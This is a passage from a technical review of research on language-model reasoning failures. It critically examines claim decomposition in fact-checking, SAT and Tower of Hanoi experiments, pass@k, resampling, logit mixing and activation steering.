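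$$\text{gap} = P(\text{combined answer wrong} \mid \text{both component answers right})$$

Conditioning on the components rules out missing knowledge, much as supplying the observations does in claim verification.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in later models on four tasks. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but did not improve between the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. Working through the steps probably accounts for much of that difference, although the two models may differ in other ways. The main tests gave each model ten examples without stating the rule, so some failures could come from misunderstanding the task.

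Newer models can answer more multi-step questions even without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 60%, though Gemini may occasionally have used hidden reasoning. These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the gap.

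Greenblatt also found that adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so the extra processing they allowed was enough to help. A test of forced decomposition therefore needs a control prompt that adds as much text without splitting the claim. In another of Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt contained lookup tables for every step and repeated the problem. This setup is closer to claim verification because the evidence is in the prompt, but matching exact entries in a table is much easier than interpreting a trial report.

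Small models still do much worse on combined questions than on the component facts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with one to two billion parameters recalled nearly every component fact but correctly answered only about half of 20 combined questions. When wrong, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This error could come from stopping early or from failing to combine the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internal activations in which the intermediate answer was present and later layers often failed to use it.

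### When splitting helps fact-checkers

Fact-checking systems often split a text, look up evidence for each part and combine the results. Hu and colleagues compared several such systems and concluded that splitting generally helps weak checkers and harms strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, a method that produced about four parts per claim raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false claims) of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%. It lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%. The harm to MiniCheck is more convincing than AlignScore's gain, which is small and started from near chance.

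They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original claim and $k_d$ for its parts. Let $e_r$ be the error from one search for evidence, and $E$ the total error from splitting and from all the searches. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

With invented values of $E = 0.10$ and $e_r = 0.02$, a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.60 on whole claims to 0.80 on parts gains about 13 points overall, while a strong one that improves only from 0.90 to 0.93 loses about 4.5. Hu and colleagues did not measure $E$, but their results are consistent with this trade-off. When they told GPT-4o to split inputs into a fixed number of parts, performance on single-sentence inputs fell steadily as that number grew. On eight-sentence inputs, F1 rose from 0.68 without splitting to 0.80 with three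 parts.

They also found that splitters leave out context, write vague subclaims, repeat themselves and change the meaning. In one test on ChatGPT's answers, splitting lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. Having a model find and correct errors in the splits raised it to 67.0%. The checker stayed the same, so bad splits evidently caused most of the loss.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that the best size for a subclaim varies between checkers. One checker was most confident about single facts and another about groups of four. They trained a small program to choose when to split a claim further, rewarding it for increases in the checker's confidence. On claims from the search service Perplexity, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12.

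The same program did badly on claims from ChatGPT. Lu, Ziems and colleagues describe the change in accuracy there as negligible, but in their table, the program's accuracy on claims with two or four facts averages about 0.11 below that of the fixed splitting methods. The comparison is hard to interpret, because several fixed methods scored exactly 0.835 with different prompts, which suggests that the checker may have given nearly every claim the same verdict. Still, the checker's confidence went up despite the lower accuracy, so it is a poor guide to whether a split is good.

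Splitting a claim can lower accuracy, and lost context seems to be a major cause. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, made three open-weight models split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. Accuracy fell in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 27.6 points. On the scientific claims in SciFact, one model gained 1.6 points while the other two lost 7.5 and 11.2. Checking the extracted evidence against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy, perhaps partly because this step restores the undivided question.

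They also describe claims whose parts are supported separately but not together. For instance, one patient's record may show that she is over 60 and another's that he received the higher dose, but neither record shows that a patient over 60 received the higher dose. A program that accepts a claim whenever all its parts pass will miss this error unless one subclaim states that both facts concern the same patient.

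It also matters which evidence accompanies each subclaim. In the rumour study by Akhter and colleagues, repeating all the evidence after every subclaim gave no clear benefit, even with correct labels. On a larger fact-checking dataset, doing this without labels lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

Most of these studies used fairly small models. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) includes stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and compares ways of judging an answer against a reference text. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, splitting the answer into parts worked worse than judging it whole. Splitting the reference text worked 12.5 to 21.3 points better than judging the answer whole, because a point the answer leaves out can still appear in a list made from the reference, but not in one made from the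 answer.

A similar approach might suit claims that drop a restriction. For the Japanese trial, the model would check whether the claim stays within each of the five entry criteria. It would then have to check the nationality criterion even if it had lost the phrase about background when splitting the claim. This approach could still miss an error that shows up only when several criteria are combined.

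## Telling the model which procedure to use

Forced decomposition helps only if splitting the claim is a good way to find the error. When researchers think a task needs a different procedure, they can name it in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, its earlier failure came from its choice of strategy, provided the prompt supplies only the procedure. A prompt that also hints at the answer can raise accuracy without improving how the model checks the claim.

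### Two procedures for one kind of puzzle

Boolean satisfiability is a useful task for testing this because it calls for two quite different procedures and a program can check the answers. A formula consists of clauses, each a set of alternatives such as "A is true or B is false". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A solver can show that a formula is satisfiable by finding one such assignment, but to show that it is unsatisfiable, the solver has to rule out every assignment.

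Take a formula with four clauses:

$$(A \lor B) \land (A \lor \neg B) \land (\neg A \lor B) \land (\neg A \lor \neg B)$$

Every assignment, including the one that sets both variables to true, satisfies three of the four clauses, so a solver that tests assignments one at a time will keep finding ones that almost work. Splitting into cases works better. If A is true, the third clause forces B to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, which is a contradiction. If A is false, the first two clauses lead to the same contradiction. Both cases fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This formula has only four assignments to test, but the number doubles with each extra variable.

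Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, gave satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas to five open-weight models. A correct answer for a satisfiable formula had to include an assignment that a solver program confirmed, while an unsatisfiable formula required only the right label. At the intermediate difficulty levels chosen for it, Meta's Llama3-70B got 52.6% of satisfiable formulas right but only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. It called the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable 80% of the time. Two Qwen3 models solved nearly all of them.

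Llama3-70B made this mistake more often when prompted to appear attentive, track the clauses and check its assumptions.

### The diagnosis from the traces

Sourav and Balwani used a program to classify each sentence of a trace by its wording, with roles such as proposing an assignment, checking clauses or looking for a contradiction. When a model wrongly called a formula satisfiable, its trace contained less searching for contradictions and more checking of candidate assignments than traces that reached the right answer. They concluded that the model was using the procedure for satisfiable formulas on formulas that needed the procedure for unsatisfiable ones.

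The traces support this less than it might seem. For Llama3-70B, the trace features separated wrong from right traces with an area under the ROC curve of 0.795, where 0.5 is chance, even without the features that directly reflect the answer. But when Sourav and Balwani used only the sentences before the final answer, the figure dropped to 0.570. Wrong traces therefore look much like right ones until the model commits to an answer, which would be surprising if the two followed different procedures from the start.

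On satisfiable formulas they describe another pattern, which they call premature verification collapse. They compared 105 pairs of traces in which Llama3-8B failed and Qwen3-14B succeeded on the same formula and prompt. Llama's traces were less than half as long as Qwen's, and 61% of their sentences were spent on checking, compared with 49% of Qwen's. Llama also turned to the final answer earlier, after 77% of the trace compared with 90% for Qwen. Both models mentioned about the same number of clauses. A trace can evidently mention everything in a problem and still go wrong, so counting the constraints it mentions can mislead.

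Most of this pattern probably reflects differences between models rather than between right and wrong reasoning. It largely disappears when Llama3-8B's wrong traces are compared with right ones from Llama3-70B. It can even reverse within a single model, since OLMo2-13B's wrong traces contained less checking and repetition than its right ones. Only backtracking was more common in wrong traces for all three models whose own right and wrong traces were compared. A warning score built from the trace features flagged 80% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the answer appeared, but only 36% of Llama3-70B's. Sourav and Balwani do not report how many right traces it flagged.

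### The rerun

They then tested the diagnosis by giving Llama3-70B the unsatisfiable formulas again with two prompts. The generic retry told the model that its previous answer might be incorrect and asked it to start again and double-check its reasoning. The proof-search prompt told it to pick a variable, split into cases, work out what each case forces, and look for clauses that become impossible to satisfy.

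| Attempt | Accuracy | False "satisfiable" answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | |
| Generic retry | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Proof-search prompt | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

On the 52 original mistakes, the proof-search prompt did 73.1 percentage points better than the generic retry (95% interval: 61.5 to 84.6).

The supplementary material describes rerunning only the wrong answers, but then the original accuracy on those formulas would have been zero. The percentages fit a set of 60 formulas, 8 of which the model originally got right. If so, the generic retry got 6 formulas right, all of which the model had previously got wrong, and got all 8 of the earlier successes wrong. That would be unsurprising if Llama3-70B answers "unsatisfiable" roughly at random, about one time in ten. A model that had found proofs for the easier formulas should have found some of them again. With only eight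 formulas this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model reached most of its original correct answers without finding a proof.

### What the prompt gave away

Besides giving a procedure, the proof-search prompt tells the model that its previous answer "claimed SAT" (satisfiable), that the formula "may be UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), and that it should try to prove this. Every formula in the rerun was unsatisfiable and the scoring did not require a valid proof, so a model could have scored 100% just by switching its answer.

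The generic retry rules out only part of this explanation. It also cast doubt on the previous answer, and the model rarely switched, so doubt alone is not enough. But the generic prompt did not name the other answer as likely. It was also much shorter, and Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that the longer prompt's extra length and detail could account for some of the gain.

They cite a change in the traces as evidence that the procedure mattered. Sentences classed as searching for a contradiction rose from 6.6% to 11.0% of the trace, and those classed as leaning towards "satisfiable" fell from 2.6% to 1.1%. Since the prompt tells the model to look for contradictions and the program sorts sentences by their wording, a model could produce this change by adopting the prompt's vocabulary. Some of the 44 corrections are probably genuine, because splitting into cases is a standard technique that a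 model of this size will have seen often, but the experiment cannot show how many.

If Llama3-70B also answered "unsatisfiable" to 85% of satisfiable formulas under this prompt, its accuracy on an equal mix would be 50%, the same as guessing. The prompt would then have changed only the model's threshold for answering "unsatisfiable". Sourav and Balwani already had satisfiable formulas of similar difficulty, so they could easily have checked this.

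### A fairer test of the procedure

A better experiment would use both kinds of formula, chosen without regard to the model's earlier answers, and three prompts of equal length:

- The suggestion prompt tells the model that the formula may be unsatisfiable and asks for care, but describes no procedure.
- The procedure prompt describes case splitting and does not favour either answer.
- The combined prompt does both, like the original.

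The procedure prompt needs no hint about whether the formula is satisfiable, because case splitting works either way. If every case ends in a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. If a case gives every variable a value without a contradiction, those values are a satisfying assignment.

Verdicts alone would still be ambiguous. A model that does split into cases may make mistakes when it works out what each case forces. On a satisfiable formula, one false contradiction can eliminate the only case that contains a solution, and the model will wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". Researchers need to check the proofs to tell this error apart from a switched answer.

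| What the model does | Unsatisfiable formulas | Satisfiable formulas | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the procedure | Right | Right, with a valid assignment | Every step holds |
| Switches its answer | Right | Wrong | Missing, or unrelated to the formula |
| Attempts the procedure but makes errors | Mostly right | Often wrong | Cases present, some steps false |

A short program could check the model's proof if the model writes it in a fixed format. For each case, the model would list the values it assumed, the values that follow, the clause that forces each one, and the clause that ends up false. The program would confirm every step and make sure that both values of each split variable appear. Only the first row of the table would clearly show a strategy choice, while the last would point to a reasoning bottleneck.

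### Guidance built from successful traces

Someone has to know the right procedure before they can put it in a prompt. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) derives the procedure from traces that led to correct answers. It starts from 28 elements of reasoning described by cognitive scientists, such as selective attention (picking out the relevant details) and forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal). GPT-4.1 marked where each element appears in the traces.

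For each type of problem, Li and colleagues then build a sequence of elements associated with success. They start with the element whose presence at the start of a trace is most strongly associated with a correct answer, then repeatedly add the next step most strongly linked to success, up to seven elements. On algorithmic and diagnostic problems, this sequence starts with selective attention. Models more often start with forward chaining, so they tend to begin solving before identifying what matters. The researchers use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn each sequence into written instructions, which they place before the problem.

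They tested 15 open-weight models on 11 types of problem. For the five strongest, guidance raised accuracy by 5.3 points overall and by 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, which lack a clear goal or a single right answer. Among the ill-structured problems, the gain was 18.8 points on dilemmas, 8.4 on case analyses and 2.0 on design problems. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points overall. On ill-structured problems their average barely changed, although one model gained 21.3 points and another lost 15.3.

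Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they do not use unprompted. However, chance could produce the same pattern. For each type of problem, they aimed for a sample in which the model had originally solved half the problems and failed the other half. A strong model that simply tries such a sample again will usually gain more correct answers than it loses, while a weak model will usually lose more than it gains.

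This would be a serious problem if Li and colleagues had compared the guided answers with the original ones. They do not say whether they drew new unguided answers. But the strongest models scored 59.0% without guidance, while the original answers should have scored about 50%, or roughly 53% after allowing for models with too few failures to fill half a sample. So they probably drew new answers, or at least graded the old ones again, in which case chance is an unlikely explanation.

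The grading is a bigger concern. GPT-4.1 scored each answer by comparing it with a reference, and for problems without a checkable answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference. "Accuracy" on a dilemma therefore means roughly that GPT-4.1 rated the answer as good as Claude's. Claude also wrote the guidance, which tells the model to identify the central conflict, the affected parties, the constraints and any irreversible consequences. An answer that covers all of these may look more thorough and more like the reference without being wiser. GPT-4.1 also decided which traces counted as successful when Li and colleagues built the guidance, so its judgements affected both the guidance and the scores.

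The strongest models gained less on problems with checkable answers, which give more trustworthy evidence. They improved by 5.9 points on well-structured problems, with a standard error of 1.6. Most of that gain came from story problems and rule-constrained problems, and the models gained only 1.2 points on algorithmic problems. To show that the particular sequence matters, Li and colleagues would need to compare it with equally long instructions that put the elements in a different order. For dilemmas, human graders who don't know which answers were produced with guidance would also help.

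The losses among weaker models matter for any prompt that supplies a procedure. The instructions for dilemmas are 1,215 words long, and Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan while solving the problem is itself demanding. A model that fails under such a prompt might succeed with a shorter one, so its failure is poor evidence of a bottleneck in the original task.

### Puzzles where the algorithm did not help

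Guidance also lowered accuracy on logical puzzles, by an average of 5.7 points across the 15 models. The best-known case of a supplied procedure failing to help involves one such puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, so eight disks need at least 255.

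In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models of early 2025 to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. When they were given the standard recursive algorithm in the prompt and only had to follow it, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same number. Shojaee and colleagues infer that the models were limited in carrying out logical steps as well as in finding a solution.

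The algorithm appears in many programming textbooks, so the models could very likely have produced it without the prompt. If so, the prompt added nothing, and the lack of improvement shows only that missing knowledge of the algorithm did not cause the failures. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers have to swap places. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either.

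The algorithm for Checker Jumping, however, is a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it still has to find the solution. Each colour has at most one legal move at any time, so a rule for which colour moves next determines the whole solution. With four checkers on each side, the colours take turns in runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves, for a total of 24. Testing models with that rule would come much closer to supplying the procedure.

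### Did the models run out of room?

Critics argued that the length of the answer limited the models. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that a bare list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so eight disks need around 2,550 tokens. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and the comment concedes that the collapse came well before it. It attributes the collapse to models choosing to cut long lists short, sometimes giving reasons such as "to avoid making this too long", which would be a strategy choice about effort. A later study of puzzles with up to eight disks, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), allowed 30,000 tokens and found no truncated answers.

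Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves needed. If a model had only cut its answer short, the moves it did list would be correct. But a single answer can both contain an error and stop early. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B was given a seven-disk puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. It made an illegal move at step 23, continued, and declared the puzzle solved at step 63.

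Could small, random slips explain the collapse? Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 96%, and slips are equally likely at every move, its chance of completing 255 moves would be

$$0.96^{255/31} \approx 0.71$$

Yet Claude almost always failed with eight disks. It failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. Its error rate therefore seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, even when it has written few moves. Randomness in word choice is not the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier with the temperature at zero.

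Shojaee and colleagues found that models reasoned more as puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then reasoned less, although plenty of the token budget remained. They interpret this as a basic limit on reasoning. It could equally be a learned habit of giving up on long tasks, which supplying an algorithm would not change. One way to separate the two would be to show the model a position from the middle of a large puzzle and ask only for the next move. If it is nearly always right, it can carry out each step but has trouble keeping going. If it is often wrong, the bottleneck is the step itself. The puzzle size at which these models collapsed is mostly of historical interest because current models are far stronger, but the same test would work on them with larger puzzles.

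### A good strategy for one model may not suit another

The idea that a correct procedure should help any model that is able to follow it also runs into trouble in mathematics. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish how often a strategy appears in successful solutions from how well it works as advice. They call the second property executability, and define it for a strategy $s$, a problem $x$, a model $m$ and a fixed way of prompting $\pi$:

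$$U(s \mid x; m, \pi) = P(\text{correct} \mid x, s, m, \pi)$$

Researchers collected 4,895 hard problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model, and extracted the main strategies from both. Two small models then tried the problems with one strategy at a time as a hint. How often a strategy appeared in solutions did not reliably predict how well it worked as a hint. Case analysis and coordinate geometry tended to help more when the hint came from a model's solution. Hints about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when they came from a person's solution, even though models seldom used these strategies. On one competition problem, neither the hint from the person's solution nor the one from the model's worked alone, but the two worked together.

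Relevant strategies did not always raise accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solved 67.3% of problems without hints and exactly as many with strategies that a search program had picked by matching words. When Liang and colleagues instead used a trained predictor to pick strategies this model was likely to use well, accuracy rose to 74.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, and each result averages five runs, so the gain is ten more correct answers in 150 attempts. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern, solving 70.7% without hints, 69.0% with word-matched strategies and 74.7% with predictor-picked ones.

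For diagnosis, $U$ has a drawback. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time unaided, and 90% of the time with a hint it ignores, gives that hint a $U$ of 0.9. The more useful quantity is the gain over the same model without the hint:

$$G(s \mid x; m, \pi) = P(\text{correct} \mid x, s, m, \pi) - P(\text{correct} \mid x, m, \pi)$$

A clear gain from hints on many problems is evidence that the model had ability it wasn't using, but a zero or negative gain shows only that one wording of one strategy didn't help. Liang and colleagues found that hints from people mainly reduced failures to find the right overall structure, while hints from models mainly reduced algebra errors. A model that is weak at algebra may therefore gain nothing from an excellent hint about structure.

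The same caution applies to the prompts that Liu and colleagues gave Gemini for scientific claims. They were all variations on judging support or splitting the claim, so their failure is little evidence about other procedures. For the Japanese trial, the model could be prompted to describe a patient who would prove the claim wrong, or to explain why there can be no such patient. This prompt does not mention nationality or suggest that the claim is false, and it also works for true claims. The response would be informative even if the verdict stayed wrong. If the model described a Brazilian woman with a 3 cm tumour, noted that the trial would exclude her, and still accepted the claim, its only failure would be not rejecting the claim after finding the error.

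## Resampling, steering and retraining a model that fails

With a prompt, researchers can only ask a model to work differently, so a prompt that fails may be too weak. Stronger interventions give the model more attempts, change its internal activations while it writes, or train it further. These can bring out an ability that no prompt did, but they can also produce right answers even if the original model lacked it. A model with many attempts may get lucky, a steered model may be relying on outside help, and a retrained model may have learned something new.

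### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

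$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k is nearly useless for yes-or-no verdicts. A model that tosses a coin has a pass@1 of 50%, a pass@5 of 97% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. Even a model that accepts nine claims in ten at random has a 65% chance of rejecting the false claim about the Japanese trial at least once in ten attempts. It is also almost certain to accept the true claim at least once, so judged by pass@10 it would often appear able to verify both.

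The hit and false-acceptance rates are a better guide because they show whether the model rejects the false claim more often than the true one.

Pass@k works better when a right answer is hard to reach by luck. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it for code, where a lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. They also use it for mathematics, where a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. To see how often this happened, they read a model's solutions to problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On a set of school maths problems, a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. On the 2024 AIME, it used sound reasoning at least once on five of six such problems, leaving out one ambiguous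 case.

For scientific claims, researchers could count a rejection only if the reply names the faulty constraint and explains how the evidence contradicts it. Just naming the constraint is too easy, because a model that objects to one of three constraints at random has a 98% chance of picking the faulty one at least once in ten attempts.

If a model even occasionally gives a properly explained rejection, it can sometimes carry out the inference. If it never gives one, it may be unable to make the inference, or it may take the same shortcut on every attempt.

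### When retrying is not enough

In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish failures due to bad luck from those that need a different remedy. They tested small models, mostly versions of Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters, on code, school maths and graduate-level science questions. They collected 1,423 failures, each a problem that a particular model got wrong at least once.

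Retrying was enough for 43% of them. The other interventions were raising the temperature at one point in the trace and mixing in the scores of an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model was trained to reason. For another 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and one of these interventions did better by at least 5 percentage points. Nothing worked for the remaining 20%.

Mixing can do something that resampling cannot. A model gives every possible next token a score, $z$, and turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature $T$, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

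$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)} = e^{(z(x)-z(y))/T}$$

If $x$ has the higher score, this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, so $x$ stays more likely than $y$.

Suppose a model has just confirmed the tumour criteria, and its next word will be either "Therefore", which leads to a verdict, or "However", which leads to the nationality line. If "Therefore" scores 1 point higher, "However" has a probability of 16% at a temperature of 0.6 and 34% at 1.5, and no temperature can raise it above 50%.

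Mixing averages the scores of the current model, $z_S$, and the earlier one, $z_A$:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = \alpha z_S + (1-\alpha) z_A$$

Islah and colleagues set $\alpha$, the current model's weight in the mixture, to 0.7. If the current model scores "Therefore" 1 point higher than "However" and the earlier model scores "However" 3 points higher than "Therefore", the lead of "Therefore" in the mixture is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so "However" ranks first. In general, if the current model scores one token higher by $\Delta_S$ and the earlier model scores the other higher by $\Delta_A$, the mixture reverses the current model's order when $\alpha < \Delta_A/(\Delta_A+\Delta_S)$. In this example that threshold is 0.75.

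Retrying can sometimes fix failures in which the model confidently favours the wrong token, because the model still writes less likely tokens some of the time. Islah and colleagues infer that it cannot, which is too strong. At 16%, "However" would appear in about one attempt in six. Retrying becomes hopeless only when the right token is very unlikely or when a solution needs several unlikely choices. Three independent choices at 16% would all occur in only 0.4% of attempts. The flip also explains fewer of the rescues than one might expect. Only a minority met the condition for it at the point the detection method picked out, and at most of the points where Islah and colleagues intervened, both models already favoured the same token.

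The figure of 37% is probably too high as well. It comes from comparing retrying with the best of four other interventions, and the best of four noisy results often looks good by chance. Suppose all five methods work equally well, succeed 20% of the time, and get three attempts at each problem. About 61% of the problems would then meet the definition by chance.

Another of their results fits this explanation. They wrote a rule that chooses an intervention from the token probabilities in failed traces, without reading the text. On the 37% of failures, it raised the success rate per attempt from 16.3% to 28.5%, but on the others it lowered the rate by 7.2 points. Overall, it did about as well as retrying (37.3% against 37.2%). Chance could also produce this pattern, because the definition selects problems on which retrying happened to do badly.

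### Committed and persistent failures

A model may also repeat an error because it settles on a wrong approach early. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, call this a committed failure and contrast it with persistent uncertainty, where the model remains uncertain throughout its reasoning. Sampling again should help more with persistent uncertainty, because the attempts will tend to differ. Always stopping after the tumour criteria would be a committed failure, and ten identical acceptances would not show that the model is unable to combine the criteria.

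To distinguish committed failure from persistent uncertainty, they measured the model's uncertainty at each token and trained a simple classifier to predict failure from those measurements. They called failures committed if the opening part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did. By this test, 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23.

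This success rate is partly circular, because a combination counts as committed only if its opening part predicts failure better than the whole trace. All 14 committed cases were therefore bound to confirm the prediction. Thoria and colleagues also chose the best of several lengths for the opening part, which favours it further. Even so, its average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

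Their test of repeated sampling also gives limited support. In a committed combination, attempts should often agree on a wrong answer, which would make agreement a poor sign of correctness. But in all three combinations they tested, including a committed one, agreement predicted failure much better than token uncertainty did (about 0.78 against 0.42).

The labels also describe a model's failures across a whole dataset, so they can't classify a single mistake. For one claim, a more direct test is to sample 20 replies and check whether they all go wrong in the same place. If they do, the next step is to push the model past that place.

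### Steering a model towards a kind of step

A language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token at each of its layers. Steering means adding another list of numbers to them while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at one layer, $v$ is a direction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the push. The right direction makes the model more likely to take a certain kind of step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. The direction does not specify what to check, so the model has to work that out itself.

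Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to ask what reasoning models have that their base models lack. A base model is a model before its training as a reasoner or assistant. Their method has three stages:

1. They sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, according to the model's activations.
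2. For each category, they train a direction that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write.
3. The base model then solves new problems. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations select a category and the program steers the base model in that direction.

Steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on average for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and the program steered only 5% to 12% of their tokens. It closed only 11% of the gap for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces.

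The cleanest comparison is between two reasoning models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other by distillation. On a set of competition maths problems, the base model scored 61%, the reinforcement-learning model 96% and the distilled model 98%. Steering the base model closed 60% of the gap to the reinforcement-learning model and 15% of the gap to the distilled model.

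Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the figure for distilled models might instead be low because their method found poor directions for those models.

Several controls show that steering did more than disturb the base model. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, compared with 20–28% when the program chose categories at random. Steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than no steering. Steering at random positions also hurt the smaller base model, but the larger one still closed 28% of the gap.

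### How much the helper supplies

Occasional pushes in a few directions are very unlikely to dictate the answers, because the directions represent general kinds of step. Venhoff and colleagues argue that such pushes carry too little information to do so, but that is not quite right, since three choices among 15 categories are enough to encode any three-digit number.

More seriously, the reasoning model may be supplying judgement. It may trigger backtracking because it has detected a mistake, and detecting it could be the hardest part of the problem. In the trial example, a helper that prompts the model to reconsider only when a claim is false reveals the verdict, whereas one that prompts it to check another part of every claim supplies only a routine.

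The helper's role is larger when it writes some of the text. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) paired a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reasoning model wrote one token wherever the two disagreed strongly, and the base model then continued. About a third of the tokens the reasoning model wrote were planning words such as "Wait", compared with 2% of the base model's usual output.

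When the helper wrote about 4% of the tokens, average pass@8 across six maths benchmarks rose from 36.0% to 61.4%. Shen and colleagues report that this recovered 91% of the gap to a reasoning model of the same small size, which scored 64.1%. Accuracy on single attempts rose from 13.0% to 29.1%, while the small reasoning model reached 43.4%, so by their figures the intervention recovered only 53% of that gap.

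The large model's tokens help more at chosen positions than at random ones. When it wrote 25% of the tokens at random positions, pass@8 was 55.2%, lower than when it wrote 4% at chosen positions. But the large model chose the words in both cases, so this comparison doesn't show that position alone explains the gain. When it wrote 13% of the tokens at chosen positions, pass@8 reached 80.0%, well above the small reasoning model's score. At that share, the large model was probably adding ability as well as helping the small model use its own.

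Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, come closer to separating the two because their helper is the same size as the base model. On 120 AIME problems, they compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. The two models' most likely next tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

| What the base model does | Accuracy | Share of the training gain | What the trained model supplies |
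|---|---|---|---|
| Answers normally | 10.0% | 0% | Nothing |
| Starts every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% | One word, the same for every problem |
| Also writes its own favourite token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 51% | The positions as well |
| Writes the trained model's favourite token there instead | 18.4% | 90.5% | The positions and the tokens |

The trained model alone scored 19.3%. The 35% from "Alright" is the strongest sign of unused ability, because the word contains no information about any particular problem. It may work by prompting the kind of text in which people think through a problem. Still, the largest step in the table, about 40% of the gain, comes from the trained model's choice of tokens.

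The trained model's tokens also lengthened the answers from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens, so some of the gain may come from generating more text. Even a small change can have a large effect because the base model continues from every token it receives.

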